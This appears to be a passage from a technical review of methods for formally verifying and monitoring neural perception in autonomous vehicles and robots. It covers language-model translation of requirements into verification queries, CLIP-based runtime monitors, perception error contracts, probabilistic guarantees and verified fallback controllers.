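The table shows that short codes are easier to verify, but it doesn't support Le and colleagues' stronger conclusion that they are more secure. Counterexamples are slightly more common with 16 numbers than with 64. The larger difference is that many more properties are undecided with 64 numbers, and some of those may well be true.

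Le and colleagues also show several decoded images that are heavily distorted, although the classifier provably still assigns them the right class. A decoder turns every code into an image, but that image need not look like a photograph.

### From a sentence to a query

Most people who know what a perception system should do cannot write a verification query. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) automatically translates plain-English requirements, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded," into queries, one input at a time.

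1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a description, draws a rectangle around the beak in a given photograph.
3. The user approves or rejects the rectangle. After a rejection, the program returns "unknown".
4. The program writes an ordinary robustness query in which only the pixels inside the rectangle may change.
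5. An existing verifier answers the query.

For a photograph x, the query has the form

for all x′ that differ from x only by the chosen operation inside the rectangle: N(x′) = N(x),

where N is the class that the network predicts. As with local robustness in general, the class only has to stay the same, whereas the English sentence requires it to be correct. The bird classifier in the experiments was right on 74.6% of images.

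Elboher and colleagues evaluated the translation by hand. The language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the object and the operation correctly in 85% to 100% of cases. The detector was much less reliable at locating the object, succeeding in 55% of cases with its best single setting and 23% with its worst. At least one setting found the right area in 83% of cases, but the program would need a way to determine which one. A user who sees all the rectangles could choose, but would have to inspect every photograph.

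The approval step matters because the verifier cannot check whether a rectangle is in the right place. If the detector marks the bird's foot, the proof will be valid, but it will be about the foot. The step also affects which images get checked. A stop sign half hidden by a branch is a useful test for a car, but the detector may miss it, and then the verifier receives no query about it.

The method can check, for example, whether the car would still brake for a given stop sign if the sign's surface were noisy or darker, but it can't establish that the car brakes for stop signs in general. The language model must also choose from nine image operations, such as removing, rotating or brightening an object, so it can't translate a requirement about rain exactly.

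An English sentence can also have several meanings. One example requirement for a credit-scoring network is that the decision "should not change for applicants younger than 50". Elboher and colleagues take this to mean that varying the applicant's age below 50 must not change the decision, but a bank might mean that its decisions about applicants under 50 are final. To resolve such ambiguities, Mavridou and colleagues propose having a language model list several possible readings in a restricted form of English. The user compares the readings using concrete scenarios where they differ, and a separate tool translates the chosen one into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or until some event.

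### Checking concepts while the system runs

Part of the same proposal, called SemaLens, checks such rules on a stream of camera images. In the worked example, a NASA rover must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. The rule contains two predicates, "on path" and "cone encountered". For each image, CLIP computes the similarity between the image and a caption for each predicate, and the predicate counts as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4. A small automaton derived from the temporal formula reads these values image by image and reports whether the rule has been satisfied. In the example, it reports success from the third image onwards.

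A fixed threshold can express that a concept is absent, which Conspec's strength predicates cannot do directly. But it works only if different concepts' scores are comparable. If CLIP's scores for "stop sign" run lower than those for "road", a threshold that suits roads will miss signs. Developers can tune each threshold on test data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tuning but stresses that a tuned threshold is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. Mavridou and colleagues do not measure how often their monitor is right.

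The wording of a rule determines what a monitor can detect. The rover's rule has no deadline, so a monitor can confirm success but cannot report failure while the rover could still reach the cone. A rule for the car could require braking within 15 images of the first one that shows a stop sign. At 30 images per second, the monitor would detect a violation after half a second, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 7.5 metres.

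This monitor runs CLIP directly on the camera image, so errors in the car's own encoder do not affect it. It could therefore complement the region test of Cheng and colleagues, which would raise no warning if the encoder mapped a scene with a clear stop sign into the region for an empty road.

### Limits on the perception error

A car can brake safely with imperfect perception if the errors are small enough. A perception contract specifies how small they must be. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe it as a bound on the perception component's error that is strict enough to prove the whole system safe. The proof then uses positions and speeds instead of pixels.

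Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. The camera estimates the distance to the stop sign 30 times per second, and the car starts to brake when the estimate is 22 metres or less. If the contract limits the error to 2 metres, the estimate is at most 2 metres too long, so the car starts to brake by the first image taken at a true distance of 20 metres or less. It travels half a metre between images, so it still has more than 19.5 metres left and stops in time. The car also stops in time if the limit is raised to 2.75 metres. With a limit of 3 metres, it could pass the sign by up to 25 centimetres.

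Zheng and colleagues point out that this division lets developers replace the perception network without verifying the whole car again, provided that the new network satisfies the same contract. But someone still has to show that the error stays below 2 metres on real roads. If the camera misses a sign, that violates the contract, and no verifier can rule this out without a description of all the images the camera could capture on the road.

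### Measuring whether the assumptions hold

Peper and colleagues replace the fixed limit with probabilities estimated from data. They divide the system's possible states into cells, collect perception estimates in each cell and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. For example, if 180 of 200 estimates are correct, a 95% interval for the probability of a correct estimate is roughly 0.85 to 0.94. The program PRISM then computes the lowest probability of safe behavior that the intervals allow.

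This chance applies only where perception behaves as it did in the original data. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new estimates and calculate how likely the new probabilities are, given these estimates, to lie inside the old intervals. The guarantee is then that, with confidence 1 − γ that the model still fits, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

The first test of the method used a simulated agent that must come within 2 units of a target whose position it can only estimate. From ten starting points, the guaranteed chance of success was between 0.69 and 0.84, well below the agent's success rate in the familiar environment, where it succeeded in every simulated run. One reason for the gap is that only about a fifth of the transitions in the model also occurred in the real system. The guarantee also depends on cell size. In a separate test, reducing the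 cell width from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the guaranteed chance from 0.036 to 0.695 without any change to the agent.

The check of new environments separated familiar from unfamiliar ones perfectly. Four datasets from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten from altered environments scored 0. But the alterations were drastic. Each shifted the target's estimated position by at least 2.45 units, more than the 2-unit distance that counts as reaching it, and the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not label them conclusively as familiar or unfamiliar. For a road camera, dusk or light rain might cause shifts of this smaller kind.

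The scores are also medians over all the cells, but the two-level guarantee needs the model to fit in every cell at once. If each of the agent's 576 cells fitted independently with probability 0.75, the chance that all of them fitted would be about 10⁻⁷². Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data can make the lowest score misleadingly small. The median score is therefore a useful warning signal, but it can't serve as the confidence in the guarantee.

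Their second system does use images. A network estimates a simulated car's position from noisy pictures, and the car must reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. Using PRISM, Peper and colleagues guaranteed a 99.91% chance of success from a state in which the car is already close to the top and moving at full speed, so it needs only about four steps. They acknowledge that the method scales poorly. With 24 divisions per variable, two variables give 576 cells and four give 331,776.

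### Verified decisions and a verified fallback

Some tools verify a decision system with the neural network still inside it. *BehaVerify* (2026) does this for behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's conditions and actions in a fixed order. In the mode used in the experiments, the tool runs the network on every combination of inputs and stores the answers in a table, so the result is exact for that network. The inputs must be whole numbers within fixed limits. For example, a braking network that receives a distance from 0 to 100 metres, a speed from 0 to 40 metres per second and a yes-or-no signal for a stop sign has 8,282 input combinations. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶, so the camera network must stay outside the table, and the proof depends on its stop-sign signal being right.

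Zheng and colleagues recommend that developers prove properties of the parts they can specify and limit what the other parts can control. Their design follows the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but unverified controller drives the car while a monitor checks the controller's assumptions. If an assumption fails, a simpler, verified controller takes over and, for example, brakes. Parts of such a fallback already exist, since they cite earlier work that verified a neural controller for emergency braking together with a model of the vehicle.

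The fallback helps only if the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor recognises a stop sign that the main network has missed, the verified controller can still stop the car. If a parked lorry hides the sign from the camera, the monitor and the main network will both miss it, and the car needs another source of information, such as a map of stop sign locations.
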